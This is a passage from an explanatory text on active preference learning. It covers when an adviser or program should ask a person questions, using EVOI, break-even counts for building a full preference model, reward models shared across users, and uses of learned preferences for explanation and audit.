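The adviser can reject J without asking anything more. At the three corners of the remaining set of weights, A leads J by 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, so A is better for every tenant who gave that answer. Without that answer, J might have been better for a tenant who cared mainly about closeness.

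The adviser can't tell whether H is better than A for her, because H is much larger and the adviser never asked about size. Under the uniform prior, H has a 32% chance of being better, and asking "A or H?" has an EVOI of 0.043. An adviser with the full model would already know the answer. So it is useful to keep the whole set of remaining weights after an interview, not just the recommendation, because the adviser can use the set to identify which new options require a question.

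The more the answers carry over, the later the full model pays for itself:

| New questions needed for each decision | Total after 5 decisions | Total reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 20 | at the fifth decision |
| 4, then 3 each time | 16 | during the seventh |
| 4, then 2 each time | 12 | at the ninth |
| 4, then a fifth fewer each time | 13.4 | never |

In the last row, the total approaches 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 without reaching it. The tenant still gradually provides something like a full model, but she answers each question only when a decision requires it.

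The number of future decisions is often uncertain too. If another decision follows each one with probability p, the expected number of decisions is 1/(1 − p). At 4 questions per decision, the full model breaks even on average when p is 0.8. If the tenant's preferences change after three decisions, she will have answered 20 questions when 12 would have been enough. If the questions in the full interview take twice as much effort, as questions about exact indifference might, the break-even point moves from five decisions to ten.

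Twenty questions may also be far too few. In a simulation of a person working with a robot, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) counted the comparisons needed to predict preferences with a 10% error rate. The best method of choosing questions took 413, compared with 563 for information gain and 958 for random selection. If each decision would otherwise take 4 questions, even 413 comparisons would save questions only after more than 100 decisions.

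A full model is easier to justify when many people share it. Companies use reward models to train language models, and the same reward model influences the answers to many requests, so nobody could design the questions around one decision in advance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing comparisons for such models, with a limit on the number of labels that depends on how hard the problem is. In its experiments, the method improved both the accuracy of the reward model and its ability to pick the best of several generated answers.

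Sharing a model among several people raises the question of whose preferences to ask about. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask for human labels mainly where AI-generated ones are likely to misrepresent someone, with extra weight for people whom the AI represents badly and for a chosen group. In an experiment with synthetic preferences, human labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels throughout. Predictions also improved for people who weren't in the training data, a benefit that questions about one person's next decision wouldn't normally provide.

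#### Combining the two approaches

A program can do the general learning in advance and ask specific questions only when a decision comes up. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a simulated car trained on many driving styles that differed in preferred lane, speed, acceleration and distance from other cars. When the car drives for a new person, it starts with a probability for each style. At each moment, it calculates the expected value of information (EVOI) of asking her to choose between two actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, and asks only if that value is above a threshold.

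In simulations, the car drove better and asked fewer questions than versions that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain. In a user study, people preferred both its questions and its driving. Like the earlier patients' utilities in the prenatal-testing program, the library of styles spreads the work of general learning over many people, so each new driver only has to answer questions that affect the journey.

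Myers and colleagues simplify their calculation in two ways. They assume the car won't ask any more questions on the journey, which makes waiting look worse than it is. They also score an action as if the car would soon learn the person's true style, which makes acting without asking look better than it is. They argue that these errors partly cancel out, and the approach worked well in their tests.

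### Rankings, explanations and audits

A single decision can still call for a fuller model, for example when someone needs a second choice. Suppose the adviser recommends A, but another tenant takes it. Knowing that cheapness matters more than closeness doesn't settle whether B or C is the better replacement. Under the uniform prior, their expected utilities are equal, and asking "B or C?" is worth 0.030.

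If there is a one-in-five chance of losing A, asking in advance is worth only 0.006, so the adviser should normally wait. But it may be worth asking early if flats disappear within hours or the tenant will be hard to reach. An organisation that has to publish a complete ranking, for example of grant applications, can't wait.

An adviser can sometimes explain a recommendation without a full preference model, so the need to explain is a weaker reason to learn one. In this case, the adviser can tell the tenant that A is the best of the four flats for anyone who cares more about cheapness than closeness. The tenant can check this from the table of scores and her own answer, without trusting any estimated weights. She may well find this easier to follow than three decimal weights.

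The short explanation is less useful when the tenant asks what would change the recommendation. A slight rise in A's rent might make B the better flat if she cares almost equally about cheapness and closeness, but the adviser doesn't know whether she does. An adviser who knew her weights were 0.55, 0.2 and 0.25 could tell her that A would remain the best until its cheapness score fell from 0.9 to about 0.53, when C would overtake it. She could use that figure to negotiate.

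An auditor can check one recommendation using only the answers that led to it, but checking how a program would treat new cases requires preferences that no past decision depended on. Sometimes researchers want to study the preferences themselves. Bajgar and colleagues mention research into what motivates mice in a maze and what drivers want, and they recommend aiming to learn the rewards in such cases.

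A reward function learned for one task can mislead an auditor who takes it for a complete description of someone's preferences. If the food-collecting robot began with an average estimate of zero for every food, its estimate for the pear would still be zero after it had chosen the right route. An auditor could conclude that the person is indifferent to pears, when the robot never asked her about them. Storing the uncertainty along with each estimate would prevent that mistake, and would also help the robot choose what to ask when a later task brings the pear within reach.
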